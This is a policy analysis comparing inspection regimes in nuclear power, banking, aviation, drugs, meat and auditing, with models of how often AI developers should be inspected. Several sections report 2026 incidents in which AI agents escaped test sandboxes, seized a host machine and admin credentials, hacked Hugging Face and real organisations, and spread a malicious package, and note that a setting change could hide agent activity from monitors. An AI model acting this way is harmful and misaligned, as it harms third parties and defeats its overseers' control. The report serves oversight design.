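The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors permanently at American nuclear plants in 1978, a year before the accident at Three Mile Island. It wanted to know more about conditions at each plant, verify the performance of staff and equipment for itself, and respond faster to incidents. In 2022 the NRC had about 150 of these resident inspectors, including some at fuel factories and construction sites.

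Under the NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, a site with one or two reactors normally has two resident inspectors, and a site with three reactors has three. At least one of them, or a qualified substitute, should be on site every normal working day. A resident inspector may stay at the same plant for up to ten years, up from seven under the earlier rules.

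Resident inspectors carry out part of the "baseline" programme, the minimum inspection that every plant receives however good its record. Specialists from regional offices visit to do most of the rest, including inspections of radiation protection, emergency planning and security. Until 2026 the baseline took about 2,000 hours a year at a typical site with two reactors. That is roughly one person's working year, but it excludes preparation, report-writing and much of the time resident inspectors spend keeping up with events at the plant.

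Even in 2,000 hours, inspectors check only small samples of what a plant does. They concentrate on the pumps, valves and power supplies that engineers estimate contribute most to the risk of an accident. The NRC reasons that if a company handles its most important equipment properly, its procedures are probably sound.

A plant that performs badly gets more inspection. The NRC grades findings by colour, from green (very low safety significance) through white and yellow to red, and combines them with figures the company reports, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. A white finding or worse generally leads to a supplemental inspection of the causes, and these inspections become broader and deeper as results get worse. A plant can also earn a one-time reduction of 25 or 50 per cent in some baseline inspections by hosting a team of international reviewers.

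The NRC's resident inspectors can't shut a reactor down on their own authority. They raise problems with the operator and report to their managers, and the NRC decides whether to fine the company, order changes or suspend its licence. Nuclear operators and other licence holders pay for most of the NRC's work through fees.

### A resident inspector's week

The NRC's *Plant Status* (2026), which describes resident inspectors' routine duties, and accounts from two plants give a fair idea of how an inspector's week might go.

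A resident inspector at the Hope Creek nuclear plant in New Jersey, whose account Kearney (2012) republished, arrived early on Mondays to brief regional managers on a 7:30 a.m. call. Before the call, the inspector walked through the control room looking for lit alarms, equipment in unexpected positions and readings that were drifting the wrong way. The inspector also asked the operators what had happened over the weekend and read their logs. At the company's daily planning meeting, the inspector learned which jobs that week carried the most risk.

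Two resident inspectors at the Clinton nuclear plant in Illinois can go anywhere at any time and try to walk through every room over a couple of weeks, according to WGLT's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission resident inspectors keep an eye on Clinton plant*. The NRC's guide suggests looking for corroded pipes, loose bolts, standing water, scaffolding that could get in the way of safety equipment, signs of tampering, and workers too tired to work safely. If an inspector can't tell whether some rust matters, a specialist elsewhere can look at a photograph.

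If the inspector notices that a backup pump has been out of service for longer than expected, asking a few questions about it counts as routine monitoring. If the issue takes more than about half an hour, the inspector should switch to a formal inspection procedure, whose findings can go into a public report. So on Wednesday the inspector might read the pump's repair records and watch the company test it. The NRC prefers its inspectors to watch work in progress and use documents mainly to confirm what they have seen.

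By Thursday the inspector may be checking that the company's own list of faults and repairs includes the problems from Tuesday's walk, and that old problems are not accumulating. An employee might also come to the inspector with a safety concern. If a certain kind of leak in a steam generator exceeds three gallons a day, the inspector reports it to NRC headquarters.

NRC staff should spend at least 50 hours a year at each site at night, on weekends or on holidays, at times the company can't predict. That averages only about an hour a week. Resident inspectors also come in for emergencies. When the Clinton reactor shut down abruptly one January, the residents at first knew only that it had stopped. The cause was an electrical fault 17 miles away.

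The inspector spends most of this week comparing the company's account of the plant with the plant's actual condition, and very little of it running tests. An inspector at an AI developer could similarly read the night's alerts about internal agents, attend the meeting where managers decide which training runs to start, and check whether a sandbox's network settings match its documentation.

### Fewer inspection hours at reactors

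In March 2026 the NRC approved the largest change to this programme since it began in 2000. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) sets out the staff's proposal to cut inspection hours by 38 per cent.

| Area | Hours a year before | Hours a year proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
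| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Fault correction, performance data and follow-up of events | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

The staff's main reason was that plants had become safer. Over 25 years, the number of events that could have led to an accident fell by about 60 per cent. Unplanned shutdowns since 2020 have occurred at roughly half the rate of the early 2000s, and findings worse than green have fallen by about 70 per cent. But the staff acknowledged that they could not calculate exactly how many hours of inspection these trends justified. Close inspection may also have contributed to the improvement.

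Politicians had already asked for lighter oversight. In the 2024 ADVANCE Act, Congress told the NRC to find improvements in its inspections, and in May 2025 the president ordered it to reduce "unnecessary burdens". The safety record is a reasonable argument for some reduction, but it doesn't explain why the reduction was specifically 38 per cent.

The staff also listed drawbacks. With fewer large team inspections, the NRC might miss hidden faults in a plant's design, and with fewer inspection hours overall, it might take longer to notice that a plant's performance was slipping.

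The NRC kept at least two resident inspectors at every site while it cut other work, and its data offer some support for this continuous presence. Over ten years, inspectors made 972 findings under the procedure for checking how well companies find and fix their own problems. Twelve were serious enough to be rated white, and none of these came from the team inspection held every two years. Inspectors were more likely to find serious problems in their daily work or when following up a particular issue. However, the data cover only one kind of inspection, and a resident might miss a design error for years.

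The NRC's commissioners kept the team inspection of how companies correct faults, which the staff had wanted to merge into other work, but made it less frequent, according to *Staff Requirements* (2026). Obadina and Siwy explain in *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes* that two people, instead of four, will now do it every three years. The commissioners also decided that a new 175-hour engineering inspection would take place every three years, rather than annually, as the staff had proposed. This averages about 58 hours a year, compared with 280 for previous engineering inspections.

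When it announced the changes, the NRC said inspections could now focus more on key areas such as engineering, emergency preparedness and radiation protection, but inspection hours fell in all three.

Another change affects which faults the public can see. Inspectors used to report some faults that had not yet caused trouble, but now a fault must generally have had an actual effect to appear as a finding. A mistake that shut down a reactor would qualify, but a weakness that might cause a shutdown later would usually count as minor. Companies must still correct minor faults. At least one NRC official formally objected to the new criteria, and the staff accepted that fewer published findings might reduce public confidence.

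Security will also depend more on the companies. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that by 2028 the NRC will stop leading mock attacks on plants and will instead observe while the plants run the drills themselves. The NRC plans to assess its new inspection programme by December 2028, so it will be some time before there is good evidence on whether the cuts did harm.

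### Large banks and small ones

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve supervises the companies that own banks and some banks directly. The OCC has more than 2,500 examiners, some of whom work full time at the largest and most complex banks, according to its handbook *Large Bank Supervision* (2018, since updated). Every large or midsize bank has an examiner-in-charge, whom the OCC replaces periodically to keep supervision objective. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest banking groups.

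By law, examiners must carry out a full examination of each bank, partly on site, every 12 or 18 months. At a large bank, the OCC counts all the work its examiners do during that period as the full examination, rather than making one big visit. The examiners update their view of the bank's risks every quarter, usually within 55 days of the quarter's end, and examine particular products or departments in more detail. An examination of credit cards, for instance, might cover unpaid debts, fraud, processing errors and whether the bank explains its charges properly.

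Examiners then rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, the quality of its loans and other assets, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market movements. These ratings and most of the OCC's letters are secret, whereas the NRC publishes most of its inspection reports. If a bank has serious faults, regulators can restrict its business, fine it, remove its managers or order it to correct the faults. The OCC pays for its work mainly with fees from the banks it supervises.

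Oversight of small banks is closer to a scheduled audit. Examiners visit every 12 or 18 months. Between visits, they study a bank's figures every quarter from their own offices and ask its managers about changes.

### Less supervision for banks

American bank regulators have made many changes since 2025, most of which reduce or narrow supervision. The OCC now treats banks with up to $30 billion in assets as community banks, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). In January 2026 it stopped requiring examination tasks at these banks beyond those required by law (OCC, *Examinations*, 2025). For example, examiners no longer have to assess the risk of unfair lending in every cycle, though they can if they see a reason. The OCC wants them to concentrate on serious financial risks and place fewer demands on banks.

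In August 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted rules with a similar aim, which also limit supervisors' reviews of past activity, according to Sanneh's *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (2026). The next month, regulators made more small banks eligible for an examination every 18 months instead of every 12. Sanneh's *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle* (2026) reports that a recent housing law required the change and that up to 188 banks may qualify.

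The Federal Reserve has gone further in cutting staff. In October 2025 its vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, planned to shrink the supervision and regulation division from 500 people to about 350 by the end of 2026, according to a memo seen by Banking Dive. A year later she announced a reorganisation into five regions. The Fed also plans to raise the size at which banks face tougher standards, according to *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026).

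Michael Barr, who previously held Bowman's post, objected to the staff cuts, saying that weaker supervision had "often preceded episodes of financial excess and instability", according to Free Malaysia Today's *US Fed official defends easing of bank oversight as concerns mount* (2025). The OCC defends its own changes by saying that most community banks have plenty of capital, good managers and low-risk business. That is a reasonable argument for fewer routine tasks at small banks, but it offers little support for having fewer people watch the largest ones.

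One change favoured on-site inspection. *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that in July 2026 regulators restricted how examiners send and store highly sensitive bank data, and proposed on-site reviews as an alternative. Sending and storing model weights raises the same problem, and European bank inspection offers a practical way to handle it. Charnock and colleagues note that a bank inspected by the European Central Bank must provide a lockable office and read-only access to its systems.

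### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design, then the factory's system for building it, and finally each finished aircraft. It can refuse any of these approvals, and it can ground aircraft already in service or order repairs to them.

The FAA has too few engineers to check every drawing and test, so it delegates much of the work to manufacturers. A company may set up a unit of its own employees who act on the FAA's behalf. They review designs, witness tests and in some cases issue certificates. The FAA decides which tasks to delegate and supervises the unit, while the company pays the employees' salaries.

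This gives the FAA people who know the product extremely well and are at the factory every day, but they are checking their own employer. The FAA can take work back if it is done poorly, as it did when it stopped Boeing from issuing final certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of them again, in alternate weeks.

An AI law could borrow this arrangement by giving some of a developer's safety staff a legal duty to the government. These employees would already have the access that outside evaluators must negotiate for, but they would be less independent than a team from METR.

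### Medicines

The law once required the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to inspect American drug factories every two years. In 2012 Congress replaced this requirement with a schedule based on risk. The FDA now ranks factories by factors such as their record of violations and recalls, the dangers of the drugs they make, and whether anyone has inspected them in the past four years. A factory that makes sterile injections and has a poor record should see inspectors sooner than one that has made ordinary tablets without trouble.

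The FDA normally inspects drug factories in the United States without notice. It has usually given foreign factories notice, sometimes weeks of it, but in May 2025 it said it would make more surprise visits abroad. An inspection often lasts several days. Investigators follow batches of a drug through the factory's records, compare the laboratory's original data with its reported results, and look at how workers clean equipment and keep out contamination.

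FDA inspectors leave a written list of problems with the company, which usually has 15 working days to reply. If the reply is poor, the FDA can send a public warning letter, block imports, delay approval of new drugs from that factory or ask a court to stop production. Manufacturers' fees pay for part of this work, and taxpayers pay for the rest.

The FDA's method makes good use of a small number of inspectors, because companies can't prepare for a particular date and the FDA inspects the worst factories first. But the method depends on knowing which factories are worst, and the FDA knows least about those it hasn't visited.

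### Meat

The Federal Meat Inspection Act requires government inspectors to examine animals before slaughter and carcasses afterwards. The Department of Agriculture therefore keeps inspectors at slaughterhouses whenever the plants are operating. An inspector visits plants that only process meat at least once per shift, and may cover several in a day. The department inspects thousands of sites in these ways.

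Slaughterhouse inspectors can reject a carcass or stop the line immediately. A plant can't sell meat without the government's mark of inspection, so it has to close if the government withdraws its inspectors. A slaughterhouse therefore needs an inspector's approval to keep operating, whereas a nuclear or bank regulator has to justify an order to stop. Taxpayers fund inspection during normal shifts, and companies pay for overtime.

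Inspections can become less thorough even when inspectors are always present. In March 2025 the department extended waivers that let some pork and poultry plants run their lines faster, and began work on making higher speeds permanent. An inspector on a faster line may have less time for each carcass, even though the plant has as many inspectors as before.

### Accounting firms

If governments rely on private auditors to check AI developers, someone will have to check the auditors. Congress faced this problem in accounting after the Enron scandal and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002. The board inspects firms annually if they audit more than 100 public companies, and smaller firms at least once every three years. Only about a dozen American firms are large enough to be inspected annually.

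Inspectors choose some of an accounting firm's audits, often the riskier ones, and read the working papers to see whether the evidence supported the auditor's opinion. They also examine how the firm trains, assigns and supervises its staff. The board can fine a firm or ban it from auditing public companies. Fees from public companies and securities brokers fund the board's work.

The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board publishes the faults it finds in individual audits, but keeps its criticism of an audit firm's wider quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. This gives firms a good reason to act quickly, but also hides some information that would help companies choose a careful auditor. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and move its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the Senate dropped the proposal.

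### What decides how often inspectors come

| Industry | How often | People or time | Strongest power | Who pays | What mainly sets the frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | Every working day, plus specialist visits | Two or three residents; about 1,245 baseline hours a year as proposed | Suspend or revoke the licence | Mostly licence holders | Severity, then past performance |
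| Large banks | Continuous, with quarterly updates | Full-time teams at the largest | Restrict business or remove managers | Mostly banks | Size, complexity and speed of failure |
| Small banks | Every 12 or 18 months, with quarterly monitoring | Visiting examiners | Same as for large banks | Mostly banks | Size and financial condition |
| Aircraft makers | At each stage of approval | Company delegates at work daily under FAA supervision | Refuse approval or ground aircraft | Government; companies pay delegates | Stage of design and production |
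| Drug factories | No fixed interval; ranked by risk | Often several days a visit | Block imports or seek a court order | Manufacturers and taxpayers | Past performance and type of drug |
| Slaughterhouses | Whenever slaughter takes place | Inspectors on the line | Stop the line or withdraw inspection | Taxpayers; companies for overtime | A legal duty to inspect every animal |
| Accounting firms | Every year or at least every three years | Samples of each firm's audits | Ban the firm from public-company audits | Public companies and brokers | Number of public companies audited |

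Inspectors visit most often where things can go wrong fast and hurt many people. A large bank can fail within days and damage the whole economy. A small bank can fail just as quickly, but deposit insurance limits the harm. Most drug factories deteriorate more slowly, and the FDA can often stop a bad batch after it leaves the factory.

The number of sites matters because inspectors are expensive. The United States has 54 nuclear plants, so it can afford two resident inspectors at each. Meat is the exception, with constant inspection at far more sites. Congress imposed this in 1906 after a public scandal about filthy slaughterhouses, and the basic rule still applies. History and politics can therefore influence how much inspection an industry gets as much as calculations of risk do.

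Past performance affects how much regulators inspect in several industries. A badly run reactor gets extra visits, a drug factory with violations moves up the list for inspection, and the FAA can withdraw powers it has delegated to a manufacturer. But nuclear plants still have resident inspectors, and slaughter lines still have inspectors, even when their records are good.

Frontier AI has few developers and fast-changing systems, so it looks most like large banks on these measures. If the government assigned each of five developers a team as large as the Federal Reserve's teams for the biggest banking groups in 2014, it would need 75 to 100 people. That is fewer than the number of resident nuclear inspectors, although people with the right skills would be much harder to find.

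### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The NRC had 25 years of data on shutdowns and near-accidents when it decided to reduce inspections. Nothing comparable exists for AI developers. They have disclosed a few serious incidents since mid-2026, under rules that still define such incidents differently. A regulator can't tell from this record whether a developer needs 200 hours of inspection a year or 20,000.

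Nuclear inspectors can also learn a lot from small samples because engineers know roughly which parts of a reactor matter most. Nobody knows this for a frontier model or its developer. An evaluator who reads one in every hundred agent transcripts may not know whether that sample is likely to include the dangerous ones. Reading them all would mean relying on other AI systems, as METR had to do at OpenAI.

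Reactors and aircraft change slowly once they are in service, and their owners need permission for important alterations. AI developers can retrain a model or give it new tools without asking anyone. Plant workers may be more careful when an inspector is watching, but the inspector's presence doesn't affect how a pump works. Models, however, may behave differently when they detect a test.

Each nuclear plant also has written operating limits that specify what staff must do when important equipment fails, including when they must shut the reactor down. A resident inspector who finds a broken pump can check whether the company is following those limits without first proving that the plant is in danger. After the June alert, OpenAI's on-call staff had to judge for themselves whether to stop. A developer could decide in advance that agents must stop whenever their monitoring fails or they reach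 the internet without permission, and an inspector could then check whether the agents had stopped.

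## How much can change between two reviews

An AI developer can change a great deal between audits. Supporters of continuous oversight expect serious harm to happen in that gap, while supporters of scheduled audits expect most serious faults to develop slowly enough for the next audit to find them. Much of this disagreement is about how long a fault takes to do damage.

### The chance of catching a fault in time

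Suppose reviews come every T months and a fault appears at a random moment between two of them. The fault does harm after D months. Reviewers need L months to report what they find, and the company then fixes it. If every review finds the fault, the company can prevent the harm only when the next review comes within D − L months. The chance of that is

(D − L) / T

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1.

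If a fault does harm three months after it appears, and reviewers need one month to report, the next review has to start within two months of the fault appearing to give warning in time. If the fault is equally likely to appear at any time between reviews, the chance of this is 2/12, or 17 per cent, with yearly reviews and 2/3, or 67 per cent, with quarterly reviews.

Faster reporting can help as much as more frequent visits. If the quarterly reviewers reported within a week, the chance would rise from 67 to 92 per cent. If they took three months to report, the chance would be zero however often they visited.

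L also includes the time until someone acts. OpenAI's agents gained internet access on 26 May. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity within days, but nobody stopped the agents before they broke into Hugging Face on 10 July. L was longer than D, so even daily checks would have failed.

### Adding depth

Real reviews miss some faults. Suppose a deep yearly review finds a given fault 90 per cent of the time, a shallow quarterly review finds it 30 per cent of the time, and reporting still takes one month. Suppose also that misses are independent, so each shallow review has a 30 per cent chance of finding the fault even if earlier ones missed it. The detection rates are illustrative, because nobody has yet completed an audit under the new American laws.

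| Time from fault to harm | Yearly, never misses | Quarterly, never misses | Yearly, finds 90% | Quarterly, finds 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 4% | 17% | 4% | 5% |
| 3 months | 17% | 67% | 15% | 20% |
| 6 months | 42% | 100% | 38% | 44% |
| 12 months | 92% | 100% | 83% | 73% |

The shallow quarterly review does slightly better than the deep yearly one for a fault that does harm after three months, but the deep review does better for a fault that takes a year. In the second case, the shallow reviewers have 11 months to find the fault. That allows four visits in two-thirds of cases and three in the rest. They find the fault 76 per cent of the time with four visits and 66 per cent with three, or about 73 per cent on average. The two approaches are equally good when a fault takes a little over nine months to do harm.

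When there is time for only one review before the harm, a review that comes four times as often is better if it finds more than a quarter as many faults. Here that threshold is 22.5 per cent, and the shallow review finds 30 per cent, so it does better at three months by a small margin.

Both arrangements miss at least 80 per cent of three-month faults. Making one of the four quarterly reviews a deep one raises the chance of catching a twelve-month fault to 94 per cent, but the chance of catching a three-month fault to only 30 per cent.

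The assumption that the reviews are independent is probably the most doubtful. A shallow review may miss a fault because it never looks at the system that contains it, and then it will miss the same fault every quarter. In the extreme case, where a fault that escapes one shallow review escapes them all, quarterly reviews never have more than a 30 per cent chance of catching a fault. The deep yearly review is then more likely to catch any fault that takes more than five months to do harm.

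Faults may not appear at random moments either. Many probably appear with a new model or training run, which is a reason to add reviews at those times. A company could also delay a risky change until the auditors had left. With yearly reviews, a fault that began the day after a review and lasted three months would end about nine months before the next one.

The formula counts only harm prevented, so it undervalues late discovery. An auditor who finds a fault after it has done damage can still stop it from doing more.

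### How nuclear inspectors choose an interval

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long had to decide how often to check that countries are not secretly diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons, which could happen quickly. The agency starts with "conversion time", its estimate of how long a country would need to turn a material into the metal parts of a bomb. In its 2001 glossary of safeguards terms, the IAEA roughly matched its target detection times to these conversion times. It used the detection targets to decide how often to inspect.

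| Material | Conversion time | Target for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Unirradiated compounds of these, such as plutonium oxide | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium, and thorium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times are based on the pessimistic assumptions that the country has already built the facilities it needs, tested the process and made the other parts of the bomb. But they do not include the time needed to move the material and assemble the weapon.

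Even so, the shortest target is a compromise. Inspectors who came once a month and reported instantly would catch a ten-day conversion before it finished only about a third of the time. More frequent visits may have cost too much, or the agency may have relied on the extra steps to give it more time.

The IAEA sets depth separately from frequency. The targets in the table cover the sudden removal of enough material for a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. Another goal covers the loss of the same amount over a whole accounting period, possibly a little at a time. When inspectors plan how many items to measure, they choose a probability of detection, with 90 per cent as "high" and 20 per cent as "low". If the shallow quarterly review in the earlier example found only 20 per cent of faults, it would do worse than the deep yearly one even at three months, with 13 per cent against 15.

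The IAEA now customises its approach to each country instead of relying only on fixed rules for each type of material, according to the 2022 edition of its glossary. Analysts work out the plausible routes to a weapon, then consider factors such as the country's technical abilities, how well it cooperates and whether inspectors can make random visits at short notice. These judgements affect how often inspectors come and how much they check.

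An AI regulator could borrow this method by asking how soon each of a developer's systems could do damage if its safeguards failed. Agents that can reach the internet would need more frequent checks than a stored model that nobody is running. These times would be hard to estimate, however. The IAEA can base its estimates on well-understood chemistry and engineering, but AI researchers have no comparable table of how long a model needs to turn a given weakness into a given harm.

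### Fixed dates or surprise visits

The arithmetic so far assumes that faults are accidents that inspectors can't influence. But a company may also take less care when it knows that no inspection is due. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, work out mathematically when a regulator should announce inspections and when it should make them a surprise.

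In the model, a company's quality is either high or low and can switch at any time. The company can make high quality more likely through costly effort that outsiders can't see. The regulator can pay for an inspection that reveals the current quality to everyone. The company's income depends on its reputation, meaning what the public believes about its quality, so it wants the next inspection to go well.

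A company benefits from effort today only if the effects last until the next inspection. If inspection dates are fixed, the company is most tempted to relax just after a visit, when the next one is furthest away. To keep it working even then, the regulator must set the dates close together. The company then has more incentive than it needs as each date approaches, so part of what the regulator spends on inspections is wasted. If inspectors are equally likely to come on any day, the incentive stays constant and none of that spending is wasted.

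For example, suppose the reward for today's effort halves in value for every eight months or so that the company waits for an inspection, and that the company stops trying if it expects to lose more than half. Fixed inspections must then come about every eight months. Random ones need to come only once a year on average, so the regulator can do nearly a third fewer inspections.

When a regulator mainly wants information, fixed inspection dates work better than random ones. It learns little from an inspection a week after the last one, because it already knows the company's condition, so it does better to wait until that knowledge has become unreliable. Varas and colleagues give the example of aircraft maintenance, where some checks are due every 400 to 600 flight hours. Surprise visits suit restaurant hygiene, since staff can clean up for a scheduled inspection and then go back to their old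 habits.

If both purposes matter, the best policy can be to follow each inspection with a "holiday", a set time when the company gets no visits. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some companies immediately and puts the rest into a pool for random inspection.

For AI developers, this suggests surprise checks on anything staff could tidy up in a few days, such as a backlog of unread safety alerts. Protecting a model's weights against theft takes months of steady work, so announcing the date of that review does less harm. In the mathematical model, if quality changes twice as fast, the longest fixed interval between reviews that still keeps a company working falls by roughly half.

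The model fits AI developers less well in other respects. It assumes that an inspection reveals everything, which no inspection of an AI developer will do soon. It also assumes that companies care much more about reputation than about fines. Varas and colleagues expect that large fines would make fixed dates more attractive, because the company would need less pressure from the timing of inspections. A regulator with hundreds of companies can also show that it inspects a steady share of them at random, while one with five developers would have more trouble proving that it had not singled one out.

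In other models, the best inspection schedule depends on what the company is doing. *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (2023), by the economist Ian Ball and a co-author, models someone working on a long project that ends in either a breakthrough or a breakdown. Regular inspections are best if the person's effort mainly speeds up the breakthrough, and random ones are best if it mainly prevents the breakdown. Safety work is mostly about preventing breakdowns, so this is another argument for surprise inspections.

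In *Relational enforcement*, Wagner and Knoepfle (2021) consider companies that are supposed to report their own violations. They find that regular inspections produce the most compliance in this case, and that the regulator should suspend inspections while a company admits to having a problem. Current AI law is similar because it relies heavily on what developers report. But a company can report only the problems it has noticed, and in 2026 leading developers missed serious problems for weeks or months.

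### How fast AI developers change

No one has measured D for AI, so any estimate must be indirect. The time between model releases roughly indicates how soon an auditor's findings about a model become outdated. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite a 2024 estimate from the research group Epoch AI that major models appeared about every 110 days. At that rate, a yearly auditor would find about three new models at each visit, though development may well have sped up since then. The paper also reports that the computing power used for training doubles about every six months, so it would quadruple between yearly audits.

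Gomez and colleagues expect findings about a model's behaviour to go out of date fastest, followed by findings about monitoring and access controls, and then findings about who makes decisions. They consider yearly audits suitable for governance and stable technical controls. They suggest more frequent audits for risks that change quickly, but note that even dangerous industries rarely carry out full internal audits every quarter, because each takes weeks of work.

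They also recommend quick reviews, lasting six to eight weeks, after unexpected events. That might not be quick enough. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face 45 days after they first reached the internet, so a six-week review that began on the first day would have finished only three days before the break-in.

**Internal models.** Outsiders who study released models may miss the ones that developers are already using internally. According to Axios, a model from the same family as Astra was running inside OpenAI by 19 July. Astra was still unreleased on 26 August, so internal use began at least five weeks before the public release. Leicht points out that a week after Astra's release, OpenAI revealed that it was already using a better model internally. OpenAI may have had that model for days or months.

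An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was undergoing cybersecurity tests at Anthropic in January 2026, and the company published the model's *System Card* (2026) in February. This is only one example, but it suggests that a model can enter use inside a company and be released to the public between two quarterly reviews.

**Permissions.** Developers also keep changing their internal agents' tools and permissions, but Charnock and colleagues do not say how often, and there seems to be no public count. A small change that takes an engineer seconds, made the day after an audit, could have large effects. During its three weeks at Anthropic, METR found that changing a single setting could mislabel an agent's activity, making the monitoring system much less likely to check it.

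Agents sometimes obtain new access without anyone granting it, so a list of their permissions can be out of date within a day. Axios reports that on 19 July agents at OpenAI used a recently disclosed flaw to take full control of a machine beneath their testing environment. From there they eventually gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud systems. In a separate test the same day, the Astra-family model found leftover material from earlier agents for making security keys and used it to create a new administrator credential.

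Safeguards can also improve quickly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes the company made in the month or so after it disclosed several incidents in July. An audit report from early July would therefore have been out of date by September, partly because of these improvements.

### From fault to harm to discovery

Known incidents are the most direct evidence about D. They also show how long a developer can take to notice harm, but this delay is different from D because a fault can do its damage quickly and still be discovered late.

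| Incident | Harm began | Developer found it | Delay in finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 10 July | 19 July | 9 days |
| Claude models break into three organisations | April, for the earliest | 24 July | About 3 to 4 months |
| Further incident with an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | About 6 to 8 months |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the second case in unusual detail. The company had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner, they did have access, and three of them attacked real organisations while looking for their practice targets. The first two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the attacks.

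A model that reaches the internet could cause harm quickly. In one test, Claude uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in that time. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

Anthropic started looking for such incidents only on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed its own. It stopped its cyber evaluations that day and had identified all three incidents by the next. So these attacks were fairly easy to find once someone looked, and a monthly search of the same records would probably have found the April ones much sooner.

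Anthropic's first search also missed some test runs in which models had internet access. It had examined about 141,000 other runs quickly, with the help of AI agents. Anthropic found the missed runs, which contained the January incident, in August while collecting records to share with METR. It then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts.

Hugging Face detected an attack by OpenAI's models before OpenAI did and ended it two days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. That order of events is worrying for any system in which reviews begin only when the developer reports a problem.

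These cases suggest that when agents escape from a test, D can be anything from under an hour to about six weeks. If D is six weeks and reporting takes one month, reviews that never missed a fault would prevent the harm about 4 per cent of the time if they were yearly, 17 per cent if quarterly and 50 per cent if monthly. For the malicious package, no schedule of reviews would have been fast enough. Only a safeguard already working, such as a properly sealed test environment or software that stopped the agent immediately, could have prevented the damage.

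These figures do not necessarily hold for every kind of fault. They come from a few incidents at two companies, all during cybersecurity tests, and largely from the companies' own accounts. A list of incidents also leaves out weaknesses that have not yet caused harm, so it probably overrepresents faults that cause harm quickly. Poor protection of a model's weights, for example, might go unexploited for years, which would give a deep yearly audit several chances to find it.

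Better evidence may not be hard to collect. Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded evaluators examine records of changes to agents' permissions and who approves each increase. Counting those changes over a few months would show how quickly an audit of permissions goes out of date. If evaluators also recorded when each fault appeared and when someone fixed it, regulators would have a much firmer basis for deciding how often to inspect.

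## Whether more frequent inspection changes what companies do

Varas and colleagues assume that companies work harder when they expect an inspection. Nobody has tested this on AI developers, but economists and doctors have tested it elsewhere, using records of air pollution, hospital deaths, workplace injuries and bank failures.

The effect of inspections is hard to measure because inspectors tend to go where there is already trouble. Levine (2012) told a committee of Congress that this is why inspected workplaces often have more injuries than others (*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*). Injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad year whether or not anyone inspects, so a visit can look more useful than it was. The best studies therefore use cases where chance, or a rule largely unrelated to a company's recent conduct, decided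 who was inspected and when.

### When everyone knows the date

American air-quality monitors provide an unusually good test of how a published inspection schedule affects behavior. Many of the monitors that measure particle pollution run only one day in six, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the dates a year ahead. If a county's readings are too high, its factories face stricter rules and the area can lose federal approval for road projects. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to measure air pollution when the monitors were off.

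Across 1,193 monitoring sites in 563 counties between 2001 and 2013, the satellite detected 1.6 per cent less particle pollution on monitored days than on other days, which is about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. Neither the weather nor the working week follows the monitors' six-day cycle, so it is hard to think of an innocent explanation. The gap also disappeared after a monitor shut down permanently, and Zou found no gap around monitors that ran every day or monitors for pollutants with no legal limit.

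The gap was much larger than average when it mattered most, exceeding 7 per cent when a county's particle level in the previous month had been above the annual limit. When the air had recently been well below the limit, there was no gap. Local governments seem to have contributed. They were about 10 per cent more likely to issue a public air-quality warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy, on days when the monitors were running. But that amounts to only about 100 extra warnings out of the 6,232 Zou examined, so others must have been cutting back too. Places with many wood-product factories, which often have spare capacity and can easily move work to another day, were especially likely to have large gaps.

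At sites monitored one day in three, the gap was less than 0.3 per cent and not statistically significant. Doubling the frequency may therefore remove most of the gaming. This comparison is weaker than the main result, because the EPA often monitors dirtier places more frequently and the two groups of sites may differ in other ways. Zou also found signs of gaming at one-in-three-day sites far from any daily monitor.

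After a monitor closed, pollution rose on the days it would have run and barely changed on other days, so the monitor had been reducing pollution only on the days it ran. The satellite passed over only once a day, at about 10:30 in the morning, and its data could not show who had reduced their emissions.

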